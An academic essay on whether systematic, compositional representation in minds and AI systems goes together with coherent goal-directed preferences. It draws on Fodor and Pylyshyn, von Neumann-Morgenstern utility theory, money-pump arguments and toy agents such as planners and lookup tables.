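# Representational systematicity and coherent goal-directedness in AI systems

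## Structured thought and coherent goals defined

A mind or machine has systematic representations when it can recombine the parts of one thought to form others. For example, a system that can represent "John loves Mary" can also represent "Mary loves John". A system is coherently goal-directed when it acts to bring about certain outcomes, changes its means as circumstances change, and has aims that all fit one consistent set of preferences. It is an open question whether systematic representation gives a system coherent goals, and whether coherent goals require systematic representation. Debates about which AI systems could be dangerous often treat the two properties as inseparable, as if a machine that can think about anything must also want something and pursue it single-mindedly.

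The two ideas developed separately. Systematicity came out of a debate in cognitive science in the 1980s, and coherent preference came out of mathematical economics in the 1940s.

### The argument from "John loves Mary"

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units with weighted connections. Today's neural networks descend from those models. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the older "classical" view, on which thinking is the manipulation of symbols in a language of thought. Representations in this language are compositional, meaning that symbols combine like words in a sentence and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and their arrangement. The classical view also requires that mental processes respond to the structure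 of the symbols.

They illustrated the difference with two toy machines, though they admitted that the connectionist one was a caricature. The classical machine has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P&Q" appears on it, the machine writes "P". The expression "A&B" literally contains "A", and one rule covers every conjunction. In the connectionist machine, a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The label looks complex, but the node has no meaningful parts, and the machine would run the same way under any other labels.

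The argument starts from the observation that native English speakers who know how to say that John loves the girl also know how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book could easily know one sentence but not the other, because one can memorise any page without the rest. If understanding a sentence means thinking the thought it expresses, then thoughts have the same symmetry as sentences.

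Fodor and Pylyshyn chose systematicity as their premise because it can be shown with a few pairs of short sentences and doesn't assume an unlimited ability. An older argument for inner symbols relied on productivity, the ability in principle to understand infinitely many sentences. Connectionists could reject the appeal to what people can do in principle, and they pointed out that real people struggle to understand sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved".

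The next step is an inference to the best explanation. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, illustrates it with a mind that can have only four thoughts: John loves John, John loves Mary, Mary loves John, and Mary loves Mary. Suppose that each thought has its own unstructured symbol, respectively a diamond, a heart, a club and a spade. If the mind loses the heart (John loves Mary), it may still have the club (Mary loves John). Suppose instead that it builds all four thoughts from the concepts of John, Mary and loving and one way of combining them. Then whatever deprives it of "John loves Mary" also deprives it of "Mary loves John". This symmetry follows from the structure, provided that each part means the same wherever it occurs. Idioms don't meet this condition, so knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket"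 does not help with "kicked the bucket".

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can be systematic. An engineer can add a node for "b stands in relation R to a" wherever there is a node for "a stands in relation R to b". But the engineer could just as well leave some of these nodes out, and the result would be an equally good network. If minds were networks of this sort, some of them should have arbitrary gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that no human minds have such gaps, and they were "prepared to bet" that no animal minds do either. A connectionist who merely stipulates that all natural networks are systematic must still explain what mechanism makes them so.

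*Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) summarizes a dilemma for connectionism. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it is not an adequate theory of the mind. If it explains systematicity by building a language of thought out of network units, it is adequate, but it only describes how a language of thought is implemented and is no longer an alternative to the language-of-thought theory.

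The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes one group of the many replies as trying to avoid both horns of the dilemma. Paul Smolensky, David Chalmers and Tim van Gelder proposed networks in which a pattern of activity encodes a structured thought without containing the thought's parts as pieces, although further computation can recover them. Fodor and McLaughlin doubted that such encodings could explain systematic inference. Murat Aydede thinks they might, but that such a network may still count as having a language of thought in an unfamiliar physical form.

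Others attack the premise. Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, argues that natural languages are not systematic in the sense philosophers usually intend. "Put" and "stow" are both verbs, but English allows "John put his gear down" and not "John stowed his gear down", and it allows "John stowed his gear" and not "John put his gear". Whether words of the same kind can be swapped depends on how the kinds are defined, and Johnson contends that no realistic theory of kinds makes them interchangeable. This is a good objection to systematicity as a universal law, but it weakens the argument less, since Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that they did not know exactly how systematic language is. Aizawa accordingly recasts the challenge as explaining why thought is as systematic as it is.

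### Parts that do not recombine

Another objection applies to the classical account, in which compositional representation is supposed to explain systematicity. Aizawa points out that a system can have compositional representations without being systematic. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) retells his example of a machine whose alphabet is John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not the reverse of any of them. The machine's representations are compositional, because every sentence it writes consists of reusable parts and the parts and their order fix the meaning, but it cannot represent Mary loving John.

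*Categorial Compositionality* (Phillips and Wilson, 2010) makes the same point with two grammars. One allows any name, then *loves*, then any name, so it generates every combination. The other is just as compositional and can place both John and Mary in both roles, yet it cannot generate "Mary loves John". Compositionality alone gives no reason to expect the first grammar rather than the second.

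*Explaining Systematicity* (Aizawa, 1997) judges the argument against explanations from the history of science. Ancient astronomers who put the Earth at the centre could account for the planets' apparent backward motion by adding extra circles to the orbits, but they had no other reason to add them. With the Sun at the centre, the backward motion follows without additions. Phillips (2007), in *Kenneth Aizawa, The Systematicity Arguments, Studies in Brain and Mind*, reports that neither side explains systematicity by this standard. The connectionist has to add "and the network is one of the systematic ones", and the classicist has to add "and the grammar is one of the systematic ones".

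*Analogy, Cognitive Architecture and Universal Construction* records the classicists' answer that their hypothesis already includes an inner grammar that generates exactly those mental sentences whose contents the thinker can think. The reply is that no one has yet proposed a principle that guarantees such a grammar. Phillips separately questions whether a standard drawn from planetary astronomy suits cognitive science at all.

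The example of the machine holds however that dispute ends, because it requires only that such a machine be logically possible. A system can have parts without being free to recombine them. Werning similarly argues in *Right and Wrong Reasons for Compositionality* that systematicity has less to do with compositionality than with semantic categories, the classes of expressions that can replace one another. Finding reusable parts inside a system therefore does not show that the system can combine them in every permitted way.

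### Systematic behaviour and systematic representation

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about inner representations, but most later tests of networks measure behaviour, by training a network on some combinations of words or shapes and scoring it on others. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, argue that the literature has confused behavioural with representational systematicity. The first is correct performance on new combinations of familiar parts, however the network produces it, and the second is a property of the network's inner representations. The two are related as performance and competence are in linguistics. Competence normally shows in performance, but noise, error or lack of memory can hide it, and a lucky trick can produce the same performance without it.

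Some animals have passed a test that appears to require understanding the relation "same" without grasping any relation. Experimenters show an animal two identical shapes and ask it to choose the matching pair from two others. The right answer is the other pair of identical shapes. Some animals found it by responding to the amount of disorder in the display.

A pass is therefore not evidence about a system's representations if the system can pass by a shortcut. If the test requires recombination, a pass is evidence of systematic representations for anyone who accepts Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Proof would require examining the system's internals, and a system that passed without such representations would refute their argument. Failure is also ambiguous, because one component may hold well-structured representations that a later component cannot use. Vegner and colleagues compare this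 to a young child who knows that a hidden toy still exists but is too distracted to show it.

Tests also differ in how much recombination they require. Robert Hadley distinguished levels of systematicity in 1994, and Vegner and colleagues recommend his scheme. A weakly systematic learner can handle new sentences in which each word appears only in positions it occupied in training. Even the famous example "Mary loves John" requires only weak systematicity after training on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", because "Mary" has already appeared as a subject and "John" as an object. A quasi-systematic learner can also do this with sentences that contain embedded clauses. A strongly systematic learner can handle words in positions they never occupied in training, and Hadley considered this level the closest to human ability.

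### What it takes for preferences to be coherent

The standard definition of coherent preference comes from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and was developed independently of the study of thought. They considered an agent that chooses among lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with probability 1. In the usual modern form, four axioms constrain the agent's preferences.

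- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Offered tea or coffee, it has an answer, even if the answer is "either".
- **Transitivity.** If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. An agent that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water prefers tea to water.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B. An agent that ranks €100 above €40 and €40 above nothing will find some chance of winning €100 just as attractive as €40 in the hand.
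- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their order. An agent that prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them. A utility function *u* gives each outcome a number. The expected utility of a lottery that yields outcomes *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ is

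*p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ),

and the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when this sum is higher. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. Give nothing the utility 0 and €100 the utility 1. If the agent is indifferent between €40 for certain and a 60% chance of €100, then €40 has utility 0.6, and the agent must prefer it to an even chance of €100, which is worth only 0.5.

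Preferences are coherent if and only if they satisfy these axioms. The axioms do not refer to beliefs, concepts or any inner structure, and they do not require the agent's preferences to be sensible. Researchers disagree about how much the theorem reveals about the agents that training or evolution will produce.

### Coherence without goals, and goals without coherence

An agent can have a utility function without having a goal. An agent that is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies all four axioms, with a utility function that gives every outcome the same number, but it has no reason to do anything. Similarly, a spreadsheet can rank lotteries flawlessly by expected utility, but if it isn't connected to anything, it can't bring about any of the outcomes it ranks.

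Goal-directedness means acting to produce certain outcomes and changing the means when circumstances change. A traveller can be highly goal-directed even if her preferences violate transitivity. Suppose she prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to London and London to Rome. Given any two of these cities, she picks one, plans the journey, and finds another route when the railway workers strike. Yet no utility function fits her three preferences. Coherent goal-directedness requires aims that fit one consistent set of preferences, as well as the effective pursuit she already shows.

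Writers disagree about whether a system must represent its goals. Smolensky wrote that a river falls short of being a cognitive system only because it can't meet many different goals in many different circumstances. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this depends on how one counts goals, since a river headed for the sea must first get halfway there, then halfway again, and so has infinitely many. They said the difference is that states representing goals help cause what people do but play no part in what rivers do. An example from Daniel Dennett suggests that a system need not represent its goals. A designer of chess programs remarked that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helps an opponent beat the program, although nothing like it is written in the program's code. Fodor's answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a system can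 follow a rule built into its workings without representing the rule. If the same can hold of goals, a system's goals may be evident in its behavior without appearing in any of its representations, however well structured those are.

### Four meanings of "systematicity", and several of "coherence"

For much of philosophy's history, "systematic thought" meant something more ambitious than being able to think both that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John. *Explainability Through Systematicity* (Queloz, 2025) distinguishes four meanings of "the systematicity of thought". The first is the symmetry in people's capacities from which Fodor and Pylyshyn started. The second is the internal structure of a single thought, which Queloz calls microsystematicity and regards as mostly all-or-nothing. The third, macrosystematicity, is the degree to which a whole array of thoughts forms an orderly body.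 The fourth is the ideal, prominent in Kant, that thinkers ought to strive for such order.

Macrosystematicity comes in degrees along five dimensions:

- consistency, the absence of contradictions;
- coherence, by which Queloz means that the thoughts rationally support one another;
- comprehensiveness, the absence of gaps;
- principledness, the subsumption of particular claims under general ones;
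- parsimony, economy in the number of principles.

These can conflict. For instance, wider coverage may require extra principles. Queloz thinks that recent networks have made Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge much weaker, and that the "hard systematicity challenge" for AI is to produce outputs that belong to an integrated body of thought.

Recombination alone does not provide that integration. A mind that can entertain the thought that Paris is north of London can also entertain the thought that London is north of Paris, and systematicity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense does not prevent it from believing both. As Queloz notes, the symmetry is between capacities, not beliefs. People who believe that humans walk dogs do not generally believe that dogs walk humans.

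The meaning of "coherence" varies just as much. Fodor and Pylyshyn use "inferential coherence" to mean that a mind that can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer P from "P and Q". In their example, a mind without it might draw such inferences only from premises it acquired on a Tuesday. For Queloz, coherence is a relation of support among beliefs, and in decision theory it is a property of preferences.

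| Term | Where it is at home | What has the property | What its absence looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Fodor and Pylyshyn | capacities to represent | can think "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John" |
| Behavioural systematicity | Vegner and colleagues | performance on new combinations | right on familiar sentences, wrong on rearranged ones |
| Inferential coherence | Fodor and Pylyshyn | capacities to infer | drops one conjunct of three but not one of two |
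| Macrosystematicity | Queloz | a body of propositions | contradictory or disconnected beliefs |
| Preference coherence | von Neumann and Morgenstern | preferences among lotteries | prefers A to B, B to C and C to A |

An argument can shift from transitive reasoning to transitive preferences without an obvious error. Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss the inference from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" to "turtles are slower than Ferraris". A mind that draws this inference can reason about a transitive relation. The transitivity axiom instead concerns how that mind would rank turtles, rabbits and Ferraris if offered a choice among them.

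The word "strive" can mislead in a similar way, because it suggests goals. Queloz defines it without reference to goals. On his definition, a system strives for systematicity if it reliably produces outputs that meet the five dimensions and corrects those that do not, and it does not need desires to do this. Under the behavioural definition of goal-directedness, however, a steady tendency to find and repair contradictions may already count as a modest goal about the state of the system's own beliefs.

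## Small systems that have one property without the other

If a machine can have systematic representation without coherent goals, then the first does not guarantee the second, and the same test applies in reverse. Very small machines are suitable for both tests because an engineer can read all their code instead of inferring how they work from their behaviour.

| | Coherently goal-directed | Not coherently goal-directed |
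|---|---|---|
| **Systematic** | a planner that searches for ways to reach one fixed objective | an agent that picks whichever option wins on two attributes out of three; a theorem prover or database |
| **Not systematic** | a robot arm that takes the highest-scoring of 16 listed objects; a table of moves that leads to one cell of a grid | a wall-follower that reacts only to its last move and the cell ahead |

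The wall-follower in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) is a triangle that moves through a simulated grid. It follows 24 separate rules, one for each combination of its last move (four possibilities) and the kind of cell in front of it (six). It goes straight until it meets a wall, then turns. The rules predict its path better than any of the goals that Orseau and colleagues tried, although an observer might think it wants to avoid walls.

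### A list of sixteen objects

Five colours and four shapes make 20 combinations. Suppose an engineer lists 16 of them, gives each a different number, and connects the list to a robot arm that always takes the object with the higher number. The list includes a green circle and a blue square but no green square.

The arm's choices among the listed objects are transitive because it ranks them by their numbers. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) point out in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* that any procedure that values each option separately and picks the highest will choose transitively. But the arm can't rank a green square, even though it has entries for another green object and another square, because each entry is an unstructured label for a whole object, as in the phrase book. Fodor and Pylyshyn called a mind whose thoughts are unrelated in this way "punctate".

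The engineer could close the gap in the arm's behaviour by adding the four missing entries, but this would not make the arm's representations more systematic, because deleting one entry would still leave the other 19 unchanged.

Coherence depends on which outcomes are considered, and over all 20 objects the 16-entry arm violates completeness. The axioms also cover lotteries, and there are infinitely many lotteries over 16 objects, so no list can hold them all. To rank them, the arm has to multiply each object's utility by its probability and add the results, which recombines probabilities with objects. The example therefore shows that a system can have coherent preferences without being able to recombine colours and shapes, but not that it can have them without any recombination.

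### A route that cannot be redirected

A robot on a five-by-five grid can reach the top right corner by following a table of moves, without doing any arithmetic. The table lists one move for each cell except that corner, where the robot stops. Every move takes the robot one step nearer to the corner, so it arrives within eight moves from any cell. If someone moves it to another cell, it still gets there. The robot has only one aim, so its aims cannot conflict, and that aim can be represented by a utility function that assigns 1 to the corner and 0 to every other cell.

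If someone moves the robot's charger from the corner to another cell, the robot will keep going to the corner. An engineer can write a new table for the new cell, but covering all 25 destinations takes 25 tables, each written from scratch.

Under some definitions, this robot is not goal-directed at all. It changes its path when someone displaces it, but it would fail if someone added a wall. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a stricter test from animal psychology. An experimenter moves the water in a maze that a rat has learned. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, psychologists take this as evidence of a goal rather than a habit. The robot would fail this test. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) does not count a robot on a predefined trajectory as an agent, because it does not generate its course of action while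 pursuing a goal. The table is more flexible than a single trajectory, but its designer also fixed every move in advance.

Orseau and colleagues give a more permissive test. They compare how well two kinds of description predict a system's movements: that it follows reactive rules, as the wall-follower does, or that it is pursuing one of four coloured balloons. The two start out equally probable, but after a triangle had gone straight to the magenta balloon, the goal description was about 940 times as probable. A table of moves could produce the same path. Orseau and colleagues accept that a goal description can suit a purely reactive system. Their example is the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo. It plays well even without searching ahead, and "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

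Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. They argue that a measurement only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. They imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns, so that wandering at random looks the same as seeking the hole. They also ask whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese wants that particular piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. A robot that drives to a charger in a corner raises the same difficulty, since "reach the corner" and "reach the charger" fit its behaviour equally well until someone moves the charger.

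The table of moves is thus a weak example for anyone who thinks a goal must be represented and open to change. A thermostat is a better one, because it stores its target as a single number and its behaviour changes when someone turns the dial. It is a borderline agent, since "heat when it is too cold" describes it about as simply as "keep the room at 20 degrees". But if it has a goal, that goal is represented and adjustable, even though the thermostat can't recombine anything.

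### Two wins out of three

An agent chooses between holiday packages, two at a time. It scores each package from 1 to 3 on spending money, hotel and scenery, and picks the one that scores higher on at least two of the three. Each point for spending money represents €100 in cash included in the package.

| Package | Spending money | Hotel | Scenery |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 3 | 2 |
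| z | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Package x beats z on money and hotel, z beats y on money and scenery, and y beats x on hotel and scenery. A utility function would have to score x above z, z above y, and y above x, which is impossible.

The agent's representations are nevertheless systematic. It can put any score in any of the three places, so if it can represent (3,2,1) it can also represent (1,2,3). It can also compare any two of the 27 possible packages without having met either before. The cycle comes from the choice rule, which counts wins and ignores their size. x's two-point lead over y on money counts for no more than y's one-point lead on hotel. If the agent added up the scores instead, each package in the cycle would get 6 and it would be indifferent between them.

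Bar-Hillel and Margalit compare this rule, which some people also follow, to majority voting with attributes as the voters. Requiring a larger majority does not prevent cycles. Even if an agent requires the winner to be better on 11 of 12 attributes, twelve options can form a cycle.

Other plausible rules have the same defect. In an example Bar-Hillel and Margalit take from the psychologist Amos Tversky, an employer prefers the more intelligent candidate but, when the difference in IQ is too small to be meaningful, chooses the more experienced one. Suppose the employer ignores differences of up to three points. A candidate with an IQ of 115 and seven years' experience beats one with 117 and three years, who beats one with 120 and none. But the candidate with 120 beats the one with 115, because the difference is five points.

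### The money pump

A dealer who knows about the cycle can use it to take the agent's money. The agent starts with x, which includes €300, and the dealer charges €10 for each swap.

1. The dealer offers y. After the fee it comes with €90, but it still wins on hotel and scenery, so the agent accepts.
2. The dealer offers z, which after two fees comes with €180. It wins on money and scenery, and the agent accepts again.
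3. The dealer offers x, which now comes with €270. It wins on money and hotel, and the agent accepts.

The agent now has its original package back but is €30 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a defence of expected utility theory, tells the same story about a new professor who pays a dean $20 for each of three changes of contract and ends up $60 poorer with the first contract. The argument requires that someone who strictly prefers one thing to another will still prefer it after it is made worse in some small way, which the book calls a "souring". The holiday agent meets this condition because a €10 fee never reverses a €100 difference.

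This version of the pump fails against an agent that takes its own later choices into account. If the agent knows all three offers in advance, it can reason backwards from the last one and predict that once it holds z, it will pay to return to x. The second offer is therefore a choice between keeping y and ending up with x after paying more fees. The agent prefers y to x, so it refuses. It has paid one fee, but even so it prefers its position to the one it started in.

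*Money-Pump Arguments* answers with a money pump that works on agents with foresight. In a version adapted to the packages, the dealer first offers to end the bargaining and let the agent keep x for €10. If the agent declines, the dealer will offer a free swap of x for z, and if it declines that too, a free swap of x for y. The agent knows that in the last round it would take y over x. It prefers z to y, so it would take z in the round before. It prefers x to z even after a €10 fee, so it pays at the start to keep x, which it could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

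Even without fees, the cycle lets whoever sets the order of comparison decide the outcome. If the agent first compares two of the packages and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins. Bar-Hillel and Margalit still don't think a cycle is always irrational, since removing one can be worse than keeping it.

### A theorem prover and a planner

Unlike the holiday agent, a database of facts about who loves whom has no preferences, but it is systematic. It stores names and relations separately, so anyone who can enter "John loves Mary" can also enter "Mary loves John". A theorem prover can also derive new statements from stored ones by rules that depend only on their form, and it has no preferences either.

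The essay *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* argues that a programmer can write an algorithm that selects actions without rating their consequences. A commenter on the essay calls logic-based reasoning systems the standard example of AI without goals, but adds that their behaviour can also be written as maximizing a utility function that equals 1 if the system has correctly decided a given statement by a certain time and 0 otherwise. The commenter thinks that the same can be done for screwdrivers and rocks, and that it is an unhelpful way to think about most things. Whether such a function reveals anything about a reasoning system depends on what the theorems about consistent choice require of a utility function. Unlike a rock or a database that only looks up stored facts, many theorem provers try another route to a proof when the first one fails.

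The essay's author replied that a prover would become goal-directed if someone used it to ask which action maximizes some function and then acted on the answer. A symbolic planner does roughly this. Its goal, as Abel and Ho describe classical planning, is a condition that each state either meets or fails. Suppose the condition is that block A is on block B and B is on block C. The planner stores what each action requires and changes, and searches for a sequence of actions that produces this tower. If someone knocks the tower over, the planner makes a new plan. Its objective corresponds to a utility of 1 for states with the tower and 0 for the rest. It represents B on A with the same parts it uses to represent A on B.

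An engineer can change either property of the planner without changing the other. If the engineer removes its objective, the planner can still work out what would happen if someone moved block A. If the engineer makes it choose between objectives by the two-out-of-three rule, it stays as systematic as before but is no longer coherent. The engineer can also replace the search with a table that lists the right move for every arrangement of the blocks. The table is short because three blocks have only 13 arrangements, and the machine still builds the same tower without representing any block separately.

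To add a second objective, the engineer can join the two conditions with "and" and give the planner the result, but tables of moves can't be combined this way. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that knows the best route to a big cheese by way of a small blue one, and the best route by way of a small pink one. If the rat averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones.

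### From logical possibility to capable systems

Neither property logically implies the other, since one counterexample refutes a universal claim. The examples suggest that this is because systematicity depends on how a system represents its options, while coherence depends on how it chooses among them. Abel and Ho draw a similar distinction between the form of a goal and the preferences it expresses. The planner and the printed table can express the same preference in different forms.

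Some forms of goal do guarantee coherence. Abel and Ho report a theorem by Michael Bowling and colleagues about agents whose goals take the form of numerical rewards that depend only on the latest state and add up over time. Such rewards can represent a set of preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth axiom about timing. An agent that maximizes these rewards is therefore coherent by construction, but an agent with recombinable representations need not have goals of this form. Abel and Ho leave open whether a compositional form of goal implies anything about the preferences it expresses.

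Small examples cannot show whether the two properties go together in capable systems that learn. In each example an engineer chose the representation and the choice rule separately, while training or evolution shapes both at once. The examples are also small enough for a table to work. The table for three blocks has 13 entries, but a table for ten blocks would need almost 59 million, while the planner would need only seven more names. Fodor and Pylyshyn dismissed storing every answer as a trick that becomes unreasonable once a task is large enough. A system that pursues goals coherently across many situations must therefore have a more compact way of choosing, though it need not be a systematic one. There may be less pressure on a systematic learner to become coherent. Training would push a learner away from the two-out-of-three rule only if the cycle hurt its performance.

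## Philosophical arguments that one property requires the other

The small machines show that systematic representation and coherent choice can occur separately, but a philosopher may doubt that a robot arm or a rule for comparing holidays thinks or wants anything. In a creature with real beliefs and desires, one property might still require the other. Fodor argued that an agent needs structured representations to make considered choices. Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett held, in different ways, that nothing has beliefs and desires unless it is fairly rational. Gareth Evans proposed a principle that, when applied to desires, bears on how many goals a systematic thinker can have.

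### Choosing by weighing consequences

Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975) starts its argument from a model of choice that he thought overwhelmingly plausible for at least some behaviour. In this model, an agent believes that certain actions are open to it in its situation, predicts the probable consequences of each, ranks those consequences, and chooses on the basis of the ranking and the probabilities.

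1. Some agents sometimes choose in this way.
2. To do so is to compute with representations of the situation, the actions and their possible consequences.
3. Agents can do it in kinds of situation they have never met, and there is no upper bound on how complex such a situation may be.
4. A finite agent can represent so many situations only by building representations out of reusable parts.
5. Such an agent therefore has a rich system of representation that resembles a language.

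The first premise is modest. Fodor granted that people sometimes consider none of their options, and that they do not always judge their options by the likely consequences. The model also helps to explain actions that go wrong. When the Reverend Spooner cried "Will nobody pat my hiccup?", he presumably meant to ask whether anybody would pick his hat up. That explanation works only if he represented a sentence he never said.

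Behaviourists rejected the second premise because they regarded actions as trained responses to things in the environment. Fodor answered that people do things because of what might happen, and a possibility is not in the environment, so it cannot trigger a response. The grid robot with its table of moves does act as the behaviourists described. It never considers what would happen if it moved elsewhere, so the argument does not apply to it.

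Fodor also defended the second premise on the grounds that it had no rivals, since "remotely plausible theories are better than no theories at all". This defence is weaker now that a rival exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all cognitive scientists of the 1960s and 1970s modelled thinking as the manipulation of symbols, and neural networks became a serious alternative only in the 1980s. A network that predicts outcomes it has never encountered must still carry information about them, but that information need not take the form of inner sentences.

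Even if all its premises are true, the argument does not establish systematicity. It concerns productivity, the capacity for ever more complex thoughts, such as the thought that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter, or to John's daughter's daughter, and so on. A system could continue that series forever and still be unable to represent John's daughter giving the test tube to Mary. Fodor needed the later argument he made with Pylyshyn to rule out such gaps.

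Fodor's argument also does not establish coherence. His model includes a "preference ordering", which suggests transitivity, but his reasoning about representation never uses it. The holiday agent, whose preferences are intransitive, has to represent packages it has never seen, just as an agent with transitive preferences would. Even a perfect ranking of consequences would not guarantee a utility function, because Fodor left open how an agent trades off probability against preference. Suppose an agent judges every action by its worst possible consequence. It ranks €100 above €40 and €40 above nothing, but it prefers a certain €40 to any gamble that could leave it with nothing, even one with a 99.9% chance of €100. No probability of winning €100 makes such a gamble exactly as good to the agent as €40, so the agent violates the continuity axiom while following every step of Fodor's model.

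The argument doesn't hold in reverse. The arm with 16 listed objects chooses consistently among them without predicting any consequences, so consistent choice doesn't show that an agent deliberates in the way Fodor's argument assumes. An agent can also use structured representations for something other than choosing between outcomes, such as perception or learning concepts, for which Fodor made the same argument.

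One finding in Fodor's discussion of concept learning points, if anything, away from coherence. In the experiments he describes, people learn by trial and error which items to group together. Those who think of the task as picking out the red triangles typically learn faster than those who do not, even though "everything that is not red or not a triangle" divides the items in the same way. Fodor concluded that behaviour depends on how a person represents a hypothesis as well as on what the hypothesis is. If the same holds for preferences, an agent that can describe one outcome in two ways may rank it differently under each description. The robot arm cannot make that mistake because it has only one label per object.

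### Rationality as a condition of having beliefs and desires

Interpretationism is the view that people believe and want whatever the best interpretation of their behaviour attributes to them. Davidson's *Psychology as Philosophy* (1974) gave an influential version, which can be stated as a five-step argument that thought requires coherence.

1. An interpreter cannot work out an agent's beliefs without its desires, or its desires without its beliefs.
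2. The interpreter can work out both only by assuming that the agent is largely rational and consistent.
3. There is no further fact about what the agent believes and wants.
4. So anything with beliefs and desires is largely rational and consistent.
5. So its preferences are coherent.

If someone bets on rain, the bet alone doesn't show whether she thinks rain is likely or just wants the prize very much. Davidson took a solution to this problem from the mathematician Frank Ramsey. An interpreter offers her a choice between two bets. One gives her $1,000 if it rains and a kick if it doesn't, and the other swaps these outcomes. If she is indifferent, she thinks rain is exactly as likely as not. The interpreter can then use bets on rain to measure how much she values other things, and use those values to measure her other degrees of belief. But the method works only if her choices fit a demanding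 pattern, and Ramsey showed that anyone whose choices fit it acts as if maximizing expected utility.

Davidson compared preference with weight. To assign weights to objects, we have to assume that "heavier than" is transitive, and it is hard to imagine an experiment that would persuade us otherwise. He thought preference was similar, though less extreme. He did not think anyone could say clearly what would show that a man preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* at the same time.

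Davidson and Merrill Carlsmith had people choose between all possible pairs from a small set of alternatives, session after session. The alternatives were complex enough that nobody could remember their earlier choices. At first some people chose in cycles. Although nobody received feedback, or any payoff until the end, the cycles gradually disappeared, and after six sessions everyone was almost perfectly consistent. When Davidson pooled each person's choices over all the sessions and counted the more frequent choice in each pair as the real preference, almost no inconsistencies remained. He could not construct a formal theory to explain this, and he gave up experimental psychology.

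Davidson concluded that an interpreter can easily find a consistent pattern in people's choices, but the method did not guarantee that one would be found. The holiday agent would choose the same way in every session, so its pooled choices would form the same cycle as before. An interpreter would still have no trouble understanding it, since it always takes the package that wins on two attributes out of three. Davidson could reply that we understand the agent only because it is so sensible otherwise, always preferring more money to less and a better hotel to a worse one. That seems right, but it gives up the fifth step, because it allows an agent to have cyclic preferences while its other attitudes are in good order.

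In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis treated everyday psychology as a theory that assigns each mental state a causal role, meaning its typical causes and effects. A state is a desire if it plays the role of a desire well enough. Neural activity, currents on a silicon chip or "the jangling of an enormous assemblage of beer cans" might play that role, and Lewis thought the states that play these roles in artificial intelligences might be very unlike any in a human nervous system. This account doesn't require inner sentences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Lewis among those who reject them. It therefore gives no reason to infer systematic representation from rational behaviour.

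It also allows for considerable disorder. Lewis accepted that a madman could have mental states with haywire causes and effects. He thought that stories about such states stop making sense at some point, but that our language does not determine where.

Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1981) quotes Dennett as holding that our grounds for ascribing any beliefs to something weaken as we uncover apparent irrationality in it. Dennett also asked what could guide the choice of any standard lower than perfection.

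The argument applies only to systems that have beliefs and desires. The systematic database of who loves whom has no desires, and an interpretationist can say that it has no beliefs either, so its lack of coherent preferences is no counterexample. But then the argument shows at most that having beliefs and desires brings coherence, not that systematic representation does.

### Symbols that need no interpreter

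Fodor rejected the third step. He held that a person's beliefs and desires are facts about what is going on inside her, regardless of how an interpreter would understand her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* describes his realism as a commitment to states that are about things and that really cause behaviour, and reports that he defended it against both Dennett and Davidson. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, called the defence "vigorous--even frantic".

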